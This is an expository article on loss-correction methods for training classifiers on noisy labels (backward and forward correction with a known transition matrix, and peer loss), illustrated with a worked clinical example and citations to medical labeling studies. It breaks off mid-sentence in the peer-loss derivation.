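# Loss correction for noisy labels: what it guarantees on average and where the guarantees stop

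## Noisy labels, average risk and individual predictions

Loss correction is a family of methods for training a classifier when some of the training labels are wrong. A classifier sorts examples into classes, such as chest X-rays that show pneumonia and those that do not. Training adjusts the model to minimize the loss, a formula that measures its mistakes on examples whose classes have already been recorded. If some of those records are wrong, a model that fits them closely also fits the errors. Loss correction leaves the labels alone and changes the formula, using the rates at which each class is recorded as another. The aim is for a model trained on the wrong labels to match, on average, the model that correct labels would have produced.

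An example's clean label, Y, is its true class, and its noisy label, Ỹ, is its class in the training data. The label has flipped if the two differ. The features, x, are everything else about the example, such as the image, the blood values or the patient's age, and the theory treats them as correct.

### Where wrong labels come from

Some diagnoses are harder to get right than others. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) compared 6,900 readings by 115 US pathologists, who read 60 slides each, with the consensus of three experts. The pathologists matched the consensus on 96% of invasive cancers but only 48% of cases of atypia, abnormal cells that raise the risk of a later cancer. A summary on the patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet repeats the researchers' caution that they chose relatively difficult specimens, so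 the overall match of 75.3% may understate how well pathologists do in daily work.

Annotators also disagree with each other and with their own earlier labels. Wei, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems*, reviewed 60 papers and found estimates of this disagreement ranging from 5% to 40%, depending on the specialty and the dataset. Fatigue, distraction, uneven expertise and data-entry errors all contribute. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate annotation error into parts due to the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable tendencies and momentary slips. Only the slips behave much like coin tosses. A confusing image can mislead several careful readers in the same direction, so asking them again will not correct the error.

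Many large medical datasets are labeled without a human annotator, by software that extracts each label from the radiologist's written report. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, asked two radiologists to check 120 images from each of two such datasets, and each radiologist agreed with only 49% to 59% of the labels. In one case, the software recorded pneumonia from a report that concluded "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". These figures are not error rates for the datasets as a whole, because the sample held equal numbers of images from six diagnostic categories. The two radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images. Still, for 64 of the 70 disputed labels from one dataset, the original report supported the radiologist, which indicates that most of those errors came from the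 extraction. Language models now do some of this extraction. Simulations in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) suggest that their errors are also lopsided, and that the effects depend heavily on how common the disease is.

For some examples, it is unclear whether a true label exists. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, thirteen expert breast pathologists judged ten difficult cases. They split seven to six on one case, and after two consensus meetings those present still split five to four. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) distinguishes this kind of variation from label noise, which assumes one correct label per example. Loss correction makes the same assumption. Where it fails, a noise rate measures only how often labels differ from the reference the researchers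 chose.

### Noise rates and posteriors

With two classes, positive and negative, two numbers describe the flipping. The noise rate e₊ is the probability that a true positive appears in the data as negative, and e₋ is the probability that a true negative appears as positive. For any number of classes the transition matrix T holds the same information:

T_ij = P(Ỹ = j | Y = i)

Each row belongs to one true class and sums to 1. With the positive class first, the two rows are (1 − e₊, e₊) and (e₋, 1 − e₋).

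The clean posterior η(x) is the probability that an example with features x is truly positive. The noisy posterior η̃(x) is the probability that its recorded label is positive. A positive record comes either from a true positive that kept its label or from a true negative that flipped, so if flips depend on nothing except the true class,

η̃(x) = (1 − e₊)η(x) + e₋(1 − η(x)) = e₋ + (1 − e₊ − e₋)η(x)

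This is a straight line in η(x), and noise reduces its slope. If e₊ + e₋ reaches 1, the slope is zero and the recorded labels carry no information about who is ill, so the theory assumes a sum below 1. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) imposes this condition separately at every x when the noise rates vary with the features.

### Risk and how models minimize it

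In learning theory, a classifier's risk is its average loss over the whole distribution of examples, whereas a doctor would use the word for a patient's η(x). The simplest loss is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Under this loss, the clean risk of a classifier f is its true error rate, P(f(X) ≠ Y), and its noisy risk is the rate at which it disagrees with the recorded labels, P(f(X) ≠ Ỹ). The classifier that predicts positive when η(x) exceeds 1/2 and negative otherwise has the lowest possible clean risk. A classifier's excess risk is the amount by which its clean risk exceeds that minimum.

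Computing a model's risk directly would require the whole distribution, which nobody has. Empirical risk minimization instead picks the model with the lowest average loss over the n training examples. As n grows, the average loss of any given model approaches its risk. If the labels are noisy, the average approaches the noisy risk instead, so adding more data does not correct for the noise.

There is a second substitution. The 0-1 loss is flat except for a single jump, which leaves an optimizer no slope to follow, so engineers minimize a smoother surrogate loss. A common one is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−ty)), where t is the model's score and y is +1 or −1. Neural networks mostly use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded class. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, work with surrogates that are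 classification-calibrated. For such a loss there is an increasing function ψ, with ψ(0) = 0, such that

ψ(excess 0-1 risk) ≤ excess surrogate risk

Pushing the surrogate towards its minimum therefore pushes the error rate towards its minimum too. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the probabilities that minimize cross-entropy are the posterior of the labels used for training, so fitting to noisy labels gives the noisy posterior η̃(x) rather than the clean posterior η(x).

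### Four models of noise

Under uniform noise, every label is equally likely to flip, regardless of class or example. Tired annotators produce roughly this kind of noise. *Impact of Label Noise on the Learning Based Models*, which discusses labels for physiological signals, attributes random noise to annotation fatigue and class-dependent noise to misunderstanding how the protocol defines a class. If a tired annotator labels one recording in ten by tossing a coin, 5% of the labels in each class flip.

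Errors in rapid COVID tests are closer to class-conditional noise, where the chance of a flip depends only on the true class, than to uniform noise. *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives these tests as another example of uniform noise, but their measured error rates differ widely between the classes. A Cochrane review, *Rapid, point-of-care antigen tests for diagnosis of SARS-CoV-2 infection* (2025), pooled 147 evaluations in people who mostly had no symptoms. On average, the tests caught 55.0% of infections and correctly cleared 99.5% of uninfected people. Used as training labels, the results would have e₊ of about 0.45 and e₋ of about 0.005. The class-conditional model is still a simplification, since the tests missed more infections at low viral loads and average sensitivity ranged from 36.3% to 78.8% between brands. *Making Deep Neural Networks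 Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016), whose corrections rely on this model, calls it an approximation of real corruption that is still useful in some settings.

Under group-dependent noise, each subpopulation can have its own pair of noise rates. Such noise can arise when developers of medical models give a negative label to any patient who never had the relevant laboratory test, which Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) describe as a frequent practice in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*. An infected patient without a blood culture then counts as uninfected. The study matched Black and White emergency patients at two US hospitals on age, sex, complaint and urgency. At one hospital, 10.3% of White patients and 9.5% of Black patients had a blood culture, while 17.2% of White patients and 19.3% of Black patients were tested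 for troponin, a marker of heart damage. The study could not count undetected illnesses, so these differences in testing make a difference in e₊ between the groups plausible but do not measure it.

In the general case, called instance-dependent noise, the chance of a flip may depend on any of the features, so T becomes a function T(x). Merging classes can turn class-conditional noise into instance-dependent noise. Suppose a developer merges the biopsy study's four diagnoses into two classes, benign and not benign. The pathologists called 35% of the atypia cases benign but at most 4% of the invasive cancers. Both now belong to the positive class, so no single e₊ describes them, and the chance of a flip depends on features visible on the slide.

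Each of these models includes the simpler ones as special cases and requires more knowledge. With two classes, uniform noise has one unknown number, class-conditional noise has two, group-dependent noise has two per group, and instance-dependent noise has a pair of unknown functions. Experimenters often flip labels in a clean dataset according to one of these models, so that they can check the results against the true labels. Real errors can be harder to handle. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, tested ten existing methods on seven medical datasets and found that performance dropped substantially under heavy noise and under the errors already present in clinical data.

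### A running example

In a simple example, patients fall into three equally large groups, A, B and C, whose probabilities of having a certain disease are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Group membership is the only feature. A clinic records 40% of the people who have the disease as negative and never records a healthy person as positive. The noise is class-conditional, with e₊ = 0.4 and e₋ = 0, which is close to the error rates of the rapid tests above. The formula for the noisy posterior reduces to η̃ = 0.6η.

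| Group | Clean posterior η | Noisy posterior η̃ | Model fitted to the records | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.54 | positive, wrong for 10% | positive, wrong for 10% |
| B | 0.6 | 0.36 | negative, wrong for 60% | positive, wrong for 40% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.06 | negative, wrong for 10% | negative, wrong for 10% |
| All | 0.53 | 0.32 | wrong for 26.7% | wrong for 20% |

Given enough data, a model fitted to the records without any correction learns the noisy posteriors. It classifies group B as negative because the group's noisy posterior, 0.36, is below 1/2, although most people in group B are ill. Its excess risk is 6.7 percentage points, all from group B.

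Natarajan and colleagues give the general rule. To cut the noisy posterior at 1/2 is to cut the clean posterior at

(1/2 − e₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

which here is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Anyone whose true probability of disease lies between 0.5 and 0.83 gets the wrong prediction. Uniform noise leaves the cut-off where it was. If 20% of the labels flipped in both directions, the noisy posteriors would be 0.74, 0.56 and 0.26, and all three groups would land on the right side of 1/2.

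Testing on more of the clinic's records would not reveal the mistake, because those records have the same noise. The uncorrected model's predictions differ from the records for 29.3% of people and the best classifier's for 38.7%, so the uncorrected model scores better on such a test even though it is the worse classifier.

### What a guarantee might claim

Someone who says that a method "works despite label noise" could mean any of several things, and the example pulls them apart.

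The weakest claim is that the average error is low. A classifier that classifies A and B as positive and C as negative misclassifies 20% of people, which is the lowest error rate possible with this one feature.

A stronger claim is that the predicted probability is right at each x, here 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Low average error does not imply this. A model that outputs 0.51, 0.51 and 0.49 makes the same decisions as one that outputs the correct probabilities and has the same 20% error, but it badly underestimates the probability of illness in group A, giving 0.51 instead of 0.9.

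Neither of these establishes whether the prediction for one particular person is correct. Even if the model gives patients in group B the right probability, 0.6, the best prediction is still wrong for four in ten of them. Part of that uncertainty would remain with clean labels, because the feature does not determine the disease. Clean labels would at least let one check the model's prediction for a patient in the training data, but with noisy labels that check may mislead because the patient's recorded label may be wrong.

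Finally, knowing T exactly is generally not enough to tell whether a particular training label is correct. Of 100 people in group B, 64 on average have a negative record, and 24 of those 64 are ill. We can calculate the 24 from T, but we can't identify which people they are. Positive records are all correct in this example only because we assume that e₋ is 0. A wrong label also doesn't imply a wrong prediction, since the best classifier correctly predicts positive for all 24.

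The corrections in the following sections aim for low average error. Natarajan and colleagues bound the clean risk of a model trained only on noisy labels. Patrini and colleagues also recover the correct probability at each x, but under stronger assumptions, including a model flexible enough to represent the posterior and a suitable loss such as cross-entropy. Both results require the noise rates. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) describes the usual goal of methods built on T as consistency, which holds in the limit of infinite data. Neither result identifies which predictions are wrong or which labels were flipped, a gap that Nagaraj and colleagues describe as a "lottery of mistakes" for the individuals concerned.

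## Backward and forward correction with a known transition matrix

Suppose the clinic in the running example knows its noise rates, e₊ = 0.4 and e₋ = 0. It can use them in training in two ways. Backward correction adjusts the loss for each record so that, on average, it equals the loss the true label would have given. Forward correction converts the model's prediction of the disease into a prediction of the recorded label, then applies an ordinary loss. Natarajan and colleagues proved the two-class version of backward correction. Patrini and colleagues extended it to any number of classes, named both methods and proved a guarantee for forward correction.

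### Backward correction

Take one prediction, and write ℓ(+) for its loss if the label is positive and ℓ(−) for its loss if the label is negative. We want two replacement losses, ℓ̃(+) and ℓ̃(−), that depend on the recorded label and whose average over the random flips equals the loss under the true label. Writing out that average for a truly positive person, and then for a truly negative one, gives

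(1 − e₊) ℓ̃(+) + e₊ ℓ̃(−) = ℓ(+)

e₋ ℓ̃(+) + (1 − e₋) ℓ̃(−) = ℓ(−)

These are two equations in two unknowns, and Natarajan and colleagues give the solution:

ℓ̃(+) = [(1 − e₋) ℓ(+) − e₊ ℓ(−)] / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

ℓ̃(−) = [(1 − e₊) ℓ(−) − e₋ ℓ(+)] / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

With more classes, collect the losses for every possible label into a vector ℓ. The equations become Tℓ̃ = ℓ, so the corrected losses are

ℓ̃ = T⁻¹ℓ

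which is the form that Patrini and colleagues use. The proof takes one line. If the true class is i, the expected corrected loss is the sum over j of T_ij ℓ̃_j, which is the i-th entry of TT⁻¹ℓ, which is ℓ_i.

This holds for each true class, at every x and for any prediction, so averaging over the population shows that every model's expected corrected loss on noisy labels equals its clean risk. The corrected loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the clean risk. The argument needs class-conditional noise, because it uses the same T at every x. Van Rooyen and Williamson (2015), in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, show that the same construction works for any corruption that a linear map can undo, including some kinds of missing or partial labels.

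### What the corrected losses mean in group B

With the clinic's rates, the formulas reduce to ℓ̃(+) = (ℓ(+) − 0.4 ℓ(−))/0.6 and ℓ̃(−) = ℓ(−). In group B, where 60% of people are ill and 36% have a positive record, the corrected 0-1 losses are as follows.

| Prediction for group B | Loss if the record is positive (36%) | Loss if the record is negative (64%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.67 | 1 | 0.40 |
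| Negative | 1.67 | 0 | 0.60 |

The averages are the true error rates, although none of the four losses is itself an error rate and two of them are not between 0 and 1.

A model predicts positive for all 100 people in a sample from group B. On average, 36 of them have a positive record. All 36 are ill, so the model is right about them, and the corrected loss is −0.67 for each, or −24 in total. The other 64 have a negative record, and the loss is 1 for each, although 24 of them are ill and correctly classified. The −24 cancels the loss wrongly assigned to these 24 and leaves 40, the number of healthy people whom the model misclassifies. The correction is applied to people with positive records because nobody can tell which of the 64 are ill.

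A model that predicts negative for everyone in the group is wrong about all 60 ill people. Of these, 24 have a negative record and add nothing to the loss, so the remaining 36 must each add 1.67 to bring the total to 60.

The corrected loss can therefore be interpreted as error only when it is averaged over many people, not for a single example. Of the predictions with a loss of 1, 40 are wrong and 24 are right, and a loss of −0.67 does not mean that a prediction is better than correct.

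That average is still useful because it corrects the clinic's misleading test. The uncorrected model looked better than the best classifier when both were judged against the raw records. With corrected 0-1 losses on the same records, a large enough test would give their true error rates, 26.7% for the uncorrected model and 20% for the best classifier. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) calls a method with this property risk-consistent and notes that it lets engineers tune a model's settings on noisy data. A classifier-consistent method produces a final classifier that approaches the best one as data accumulate, but it may not give a correct risk for other models.

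### Variance and negative losses

The corrected loss has the right average but it varies more from person to person. In group B, the ordinary 0-1 loss has a variance of 0.24, and the corrected loss has a variance of 0.64 for either prediction. The clinic would need about 2.7 times as many people to estimate the average with the same precision. In general the variance of the corrected 0-1 loss at x is

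η̃(x)(1 − η̃(x)) / (1 − e₊ − e₋)²

so it grows quickly as the two noise rates approach a sum of 1. If both rates were 0.45, the corrected losses would be −4.5 for a prediction that matches the record and 5.5 for one that does not, and the variance in group B would be about a hundred times that of the clean loss. If both were 0.5, the two rows of T would be identical and T would have no inverse. With more classes, T also lacks an inverse whenever one row is a weighted mixture of the others. Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing a nearly singular T with the identity matrix before inverting it. This keeps the coefficients small, but the result is no longer the inverse of the true T, so the estimate is no longer unbiased.

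When the noise rates all equal e, the corrected 0-1 loss is (ℓ − e)/(1 − 2e), as van Rooyen and Williamson note. This is the original loss ℓ shifted and rescaled, so the same classifier minimizes both. That is why uniform noise left all three groups on the right side of the cut-off in the running example.

Negative losses cause a different problem once a surrogate replaces the 0-1 loss. For the logistic loss with score t, the clinic's correction gives

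ℓ̃(+) = log(1 + exp(−t)) − (2/3)t

The correction adds only a linear term, which has no curvature, so the corrected loss remains convex and every local minimum is a global minimum. Natarajan and colleagues prove that convexity is also preserved for any convex loss whose second derivative in t is the same for both labels, such as the squared loss. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, does not meet this condition, and its corrected version is not convex in general.

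The line also slopes downward without limit, so raising the score of a person with a positive record always lowers the corrected loss. Across group B as a whole this does no harm, because people with negative records get the same score and their losses rise faster. The average loss over the group is log(1 + exp(−t)) + 0.4t, which is smallest at the correct predicted probability of 0.6. But a large neural network can often tell individual training examples apart and raise the scores of the positive records alone. The training loss then falls towards minus infinity while the model learns little about the disease. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* leaves backward correction out of its main analysis because of this instability.

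### A bound for finite samples

Unbiasedness concerns the average for a fixed model, whereas training picks the model with the lowest corrected loss on one sample. Natarajan and colleagues bound what can go wrong. Let f̂ be the model that training picks from a class F using n noisy examples, and let R be the clean risk under the surrogate loss. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f̂) ≤ min R(f) + 4 L̃ ℜ(F) + 2 √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

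where the minimum is over the models in F.

The first term on the right is the best that any model in the class can do. In the second, ℜ(F) is the Rademacher complexity of the class, a measure of how well its models can fit purely random labels. For linear models with weights of limited size it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. L̃ is the steepest slope of the corrected loss. If the ordinary loss has a slope of at most L, then

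L̃ = L (1 + |e₊ − e₋|) / (1 − e₊ − e₋) ≤ 2L / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

For the clinic, the value is 1.4/0.6, or about 2.3, times L. Since the second term falls as 1/√n, the clinic needs about 5.4 times as many examples to match the term's value with clean labels. The third term, as Natarajan and colleagues state it, applies to a loss whose values span at most 1. A corrected loss spans more, so this term should also grow with the noise. It does in van Rooyen and Williamson's version, which includes the largest corrected loss as a factor.

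If the surrogate loss is classification-calibrated and the function class grows at a suitable rate with the sample size, the bound implies that the true error rate approaches the lowest possible one. Noise increases the constants in the bound but doesn't change its 1/√n rate.

Some of this penalty is unavoidable. Van Rooyen and Williamson show that a standard method of proving worst-case lower bounds gives the same bound for n noisy labels as for (1 − e₊ − e₋)n clean ones. For 1,000 of the clinic's records, the bound is therefore the same as for 600 correctly labeled ones, whatever the algorithm.

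The effect can be severe with small samples. Natarajan and colleagues applied the corrected logistic loss to a heart-disease dataset of 270 patients. Accuracy was 84.4% with noise rates of 0.3 and 0.1, but fell to 57.0% when both rates were 0.4, which reduced 1 − e₊ − e₋ from 0.6 to 0.2. Always predicting the more common class would give 55.6%. They chose the noise rates for the correction by cross-validation instead of using the true ones, which may account for part of the drop.

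### Forward correction

Forward correction avoids the inverse during training. It has four steps:

1. From the features x, the model computes p, its probabilities for the true classes.
2. The training program multiplies p by the transpose of T. The result, q = Tᵀp, is the model's prediction for the recorded label. With two classes this is q = e₋ + (1 − e₊ − e₋)p, where p and q are now the probabilities of the positive class.
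3. The program computes the loss of q on the recorded label and adjusts the model to reduce it.
4. After training, the user drops T and takes p as the prediction for new people.

In the clinic, q = 0.6p. In group B, 36% of people have a positive record, and the cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted share matches the actual share. So 0.6p = 0.36, which gives p = 0.6, the clean posterior. In the same way, the recorded shares of 0.54 in group A and 0.06 in group C give p = 0.9 and p = 0.1.

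Under ordinary cross-entropy, a negative record pulls the predicted probability of illness towards 0. *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that under forward correction, it pulls towards the probability of illness given the model's current prediction and the record. At p = 0.6, that probability is 0.24/0.64, or 0.375. A positive record pulls towards 1. The two targets average to 0.36 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.375 = 0.6, so the pulls balance at 0.6, as they should. Each of the 64 negative records exerts the same pull, whether or not the person is ill.

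The general proof needs a condition on the loss. Toner and Storkey (2023), in *Label Noise*, call a loss proper if, for labels drawn from any distribution, its expected value is smallest when the prediction equals that distribution. The loss is strictly proper if no other prediction achieves that minimum. Cross-entropy and the squared loss on probabilities are both strictly proper. A network's final layer produces unrestricted scores, which a function such as the softmax converts to probabilities. A proper composite loss combines a proper loss with an invertible function of this kind. The inverse of that function, which maps probabilities to scores, is called the link function.

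Patrini and colleagues' theorem states that if T is invertible and the loss is proper composite, then the forward-corrected loss on noisy labels has the same minimizer as the original loss on clean labels. To see why, let η(x) and η̃(x) stand for the vectors of clean and noisy class probabilities at x. Class-conditional noise gives η̃(x) = Tᵀη(x). The corrected loss compares Tᵀp with labels drawn from η̃(x). Since the underlying loss is strictly proper, its expected value is smallest when

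Tᵀp = η̃(x) = Tᵀη(x)

and because T is invertible, p must equal η(x). The link function then converts this p to the same scores that clean labels would have produced. Patrini and colleagues phrase the argument slightly differently. They absorb T into the link function, so that the corrected loss is itself proper composite with a new link. Either way, the inverse of T appears in the proof and the training program never has to compute it.

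The condition on the loss does real work. Consider the absolute loss, 1 minus the probability given to the recorded label, which is not proper. In group B its expected value after forward correction is

0.36(1 − 0.6p) + 0.64(0.6p) = 0.36 + 0.168p

which is smallest at p = 0. Forward correction with this loss would classify group B as negative, even with T exactly right.

### Why forward correction promises less

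Backward correction gives the correct clean risk for every model, while forward correction guarantees only that the best model is the same as under the clean loss. Patrini and colleagues acknowledge this difference. Away from the minimum, the forward loss can rank models in the wrong order, as it does with these values for group B.

| Probability the model gives group B | Cross-entropy on true labels | Forward-corrected cross-entropy on records |
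|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.72 |

Both columns are lowest at 0.6, but 0.3 has a lower loss than 0.9 on true labels and a higher loss on the records. The order changes because a model that gives a 90% chance of illness predicts only 54% positive records after its prediction passes through T, so overconfidence about illness adds little to the loss on the records.

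The reversal does not matter if the model can output 0.6, but suppose it can output only 0.3 or 0.9. Training on true labels would then give 0.3 for group B, and so would backward correction, because its average loss equals the clean one. Forward correction would give 0.9. Here 0.9 happens to produce the better yes-or-no decision, since most of the group is ill, but with other numbers forward correction can produce the worse decision. Suppose 40% of a group is ill and the model can output only 0.05 or 0.9. Clean cross-entropy is lower at 0.05 (1.23 against 1.42), but the forward loss is lower at 0.9 (0.74 against 0.86), so forward correction would classify a mostly healthy group as ill.

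Forward correction can still match training on clean labels when the model class is restricted. For example, if the model had to give groups A and B the same probability, both methods would produce the groups' average, 0.75. But the theorem guarantees a match only if the class can represent the clean posterior.

### From noisy excess risk to clean excess risk

Training seldom reaches the exact minimum, so it matters how much clean error can remain when a model is only close to the best fit for the noisy labels. Zhang, Lee and Agarwal (2021) answer this in *Learning from Noisy Labels with No Change to the Training Process* for a method that uses T only after training. They fit an ordinary model to the noisy labels to estimate the noisy posterior, then correct the decision rule when making predictions. For the clinic, a clean posterior of 0.5 corresponds to a noisy one of 0.3, so it would classify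 a person as positive if the estimated noisy posterior exceeded 0.3.

With two classes the argument is short. In the clinic, a wrong side of the cut-off at x adds |2η(x) − 1| to the error rate there, which equals 2|η̃(x) − 0.3|/0.6. It can happen only if the estimate and the true noisy posterior lie on opposite sides of 0.3, and then the estimate is off by at least |η̃(x) − 0.3|. The same reasoning with general noise rates gives

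excess clean risk ≤ [2 / (1 − e₊ − e₋)] × average error in the estimated noisy posterior

If the clinic's estimates are off by 0.03 on average, its classifier's error rate is at most 10 percentage points above the minimum.

For any number of classes, Zhang, Lee and Agarwal prove a bound of the same kind. Stated for a model fitted with cross-entropy, it is

excess clean risk ≤ 2c ‖T⁻¹‖₂ √(2 × excess noisy cross-entropy)

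Here c depends on the loss being bounded and equals 1 for the two-class 0-1 loss. The norm ‖T⁻¹‖₂ is the largest factor by which T⁻¹ can stretch a vector. It is about 1.85 for the clinic and grows without limit as T approaches a matrix with no inverse. Because of the square root, halving the bound requires cutting the excess noisy cross-entropy to a quarter. The bound also covers forward correction, since Tᵀp is an estimate of the noisy posterior and correcting it gives the same decision as p.

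In their simulations with five classes and up to 40,000 noisy training examples, the model generally needed more data to reach a given accuracy when ‖T⁻¹‖₂ was larger.

Forward correction needs a model class that contains the clean posterior, while correction after training needs one that contains the noisy posterior. If the clean posterior follows a logistic curve that rises from 0 to 1, the clinic's noisy posterior rises only to 0.6, and no logistic regression can reproduce it exactly. Zhang, Lee and Agarwal note that their own simulations had a similar mismatch, although it made no visible difference to the results.

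Natarajan and colleagues reach the same cut-off by weighting mistakes. They give weight 1 − α to predicting negative when the record is positive and weight α to predicting positive when it is negative, with α = (1 − e₊ + e₋)/2. For every classifier, the weighted error on noisy labels then equals the clean error rate times (1 − e₊ − e₋)/2, plus a constant. In the clinic α is 0.3, so a mistake on a positive record gets weight 0.7 and one on a negative record gets 0.3. Many standard training programs accept class weights, so this correction may need no new code.

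All these methods use information that the records do not contain. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, analyze a learner that lacks this information and simply fits the noisy labels. With two classes, their measure of signal at x is (η̃(x) − 1/2)/(η(x) − 1/2), or zero if that is negative. For any positive κ, the clean excess risk is at most the share of people whose signal is κ or less, plus the noisy excess risk divided by κ. Uniform noise below 50% gives everyone the same positive signal, so fitting the noisy labels well is enough. In the clinic, the signal is 0.1 in group A, zero in group B and 1.1 in group C. For group B, more records would only make the wrong answer more certain. Zhu and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no learner can do much better without further assumptions. One such assumption is that T is known, which allows the clinic to classify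 group B correctly.

### Early experiments and a later rerun

Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections by flipping labels in clean datasets, mostly between similar classes such as cat and dog, and giving the training program the true T. With 60% of labels flipped in the affected classes, an uncorrected network classified 53.0% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly. Backward correction raised this to 93.0% and forward correction to 97.3%. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in a hundred classes, accuracy in a single run was 17.1% without correction, 36.8% with backward correction and 68.4% with forward correction. With a 20% flip rate on CIFAR-100, however, backward correction lowered accuracy from 63.5% to 53.8%. On a million clothing images with real label errors, the two corrections added less than one percentage point.

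The theorems show that both corrections have the same optimum with unlimited data, so Patrini and colleagues looked to optimization to explain why forward correction performs better. The entries of T⁻¹ can differ by orders of magnitude, which makes the backward-corrected loss harder to minimize.

Zhang, Lee and Agarwal later reran these experiments with more flip rates. Their results with a known T on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes, show the effect of a nearly singular matrix.

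| Flip rate for affected classes | No correction | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87.0% | 84.1% | 88.7% |
| 45% | 76.6% | 61.9% | 85.7% |
| 55% | 63.8% | 57.4% | 85.1% |
| 60% | 58.1% | 70.1% | 87.0% |
| 65% | 54.8% | 74.9% | 87.1% |

Cat and dog labels are swapped at the same rate in this design, so T has no inverse when that rate is 50%. Backward correction does worst just below and just above 50% and improves as the noise increases further because, when T is known, a label that is wrong 65% of the time is more informative than one that is wrong half the time. Forward correction suffers much less, but it is not always better. On the MNIST digits with a 60% flip rate, backward correction reached 90.7% accuracy and forward correction reached 87.5%.

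Researchers still use forward correction as a baseline. In the 2026 experiments by Zhang, Li and colleagues, it reached 89.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when half the labels were randomly wrong, but only 24.9% on CIFAR-100 with 80% wrong. Stopping the training early raised the CIFAR-100 accuracy to 27.8%, which suggests that networks can overfit noisy labels even when T is exactly right.

### The assumptions behind the guarantees

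- T is known and has an inverse. In practice someone usually has to estimate it, and the closer it is to having no inverse, the more data every method needs.
- The noise is class-conditional. Both proofs apply one T to every x. If the flip probabilities vary with the features, the same algebra works with the correct T(x) at each x, but a single average matrix in its place carries no general guarantee.
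- The loss fits the method. Backward correction is unbiased for any bounded loss, and forward correction requires a strictly proper one.
- The model class is rich enough. Forward correction needs a class that contains the clean posterior. Backward correction targets the best model within any class, but that model can still be far from the lowest possible risk if the class is poor.
- There is enough data. The equalities hold for averages over the whole population, and on a finite sample the model with the lowest corrected training loss need not have a low clean risk, especially if it is flexible enough to fit each record separately.

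## Peer loss: correction without stated noise rates

Backward and forward correction both need the noise rates, and a clinic that has only its own records may not know them. *Peer Loss Functions* (Liu and Guo, 2020) proposes a loss that can be computed from the noisy labels alone, as long as e₊ + e₋ is below 1. But unless the two true classes are equally common, the classifier that minimizes peer loss may not be the one with the lowest error rate.

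### Origin in peer prediction

Peer prediction is a set of techniques for rewarding honest reports when nobody can check them against the truth. Suppose a hospital wants two radiologists to read scans carefully but can't check their readings. Paying them whenever they agree could reward carelessness, because if 90% of the scans are normal, a radiologist who calls every scan normal without looking will agree with an accurate colleague 90% of the time.

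Correlated agreement, a scoring rule developed by Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) and Shnayder and colleagues (2016), removes the reward for this. A radiologist gains a point for agreeing with the colleague about the same scan and loses a point if their reports on two different scans match. The careless radiologist matches the colleague 90% of the time in both cases, and so scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 on average. Two accurate radiologists agree on every shared scan and on 82% of the mismatched ones (0.9² + 0.1²), so each scores 1 − 0.82 = 0.18 on average. Under suitable conditions, honest reporting is each person's best strategy as long as the others are honest.

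Liu and Guo replace one radiologist with the classifier and the other with the noisy label. The classifier gets credit only to the extent that it matches the noisy labels more often than expected by chance.

### The algorithm

For each training example, with features x and recorded label ỹ, the program does the following:

1. It computes the ordinary loss of the model's prediction for x on the label ỹ.
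2. It draws two other training examples at random and takes the features x₁ from the first and the recorded label ỹ₂ from the second.
3. It computes the loss of the model's prediction for x₁ on the label ỹ₂, which belongs to someone else.
4. It subtracts the second loss from the first:

ℓ_peer = ℓ(f(x), ỹ) − ℓ(f(x₁), ỹ₂)

Training then minimizes the average of ℓ_peer over the dataset in the usual way. Neither e₊ nor e₋ appears anywhere.

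### Why the noise rates drop out

Write 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and let q = P(Ỹ = 1) be the share of positive records. With the 0-1 loss, the first term of peer loss averages to the rate at which the classifier disagrees with the records:

P(f(X) ≠ Ỹ) = P(f = 1) + q − 2P(f = 1, Ỹ = 1)

In a mismatched pair the features and the label are independent, so the joint probability at the end becomes the product P(f = 1)q. Everything else cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

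expected peer loss = −2[P(f = 1, Ỹ = 1) − P(f = 1)q] = −2 Cov(f(X), Ỹ)

Minimizing peer loss therefore means maximizing the covariance between the predictions and the recorded labels. Class-conditional noise gives η̃(x) = e₋ + (1 − e₊ − e₋)η(x), as before. Adding a constant does not change a covariance, and the slope multiplies it:

Cov(f(X), Ỹ) = (1 − e₊ − e₋) Cov(f(X), Y)

The factor is positive and the same for every classifier, so the classifier with the lowest peer loss on noisy labels also has the lowest on clean labels. If the noise rates summed to more than 1, the factor would be negative and training would favor the worst classifier.

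Liu and Guo prove the same invariance for any loss. In the notation of the previous section, where ℓ(+) and ℓ(−) are the losses of one prediction under the two labels, the expected peer loss is the average over x of

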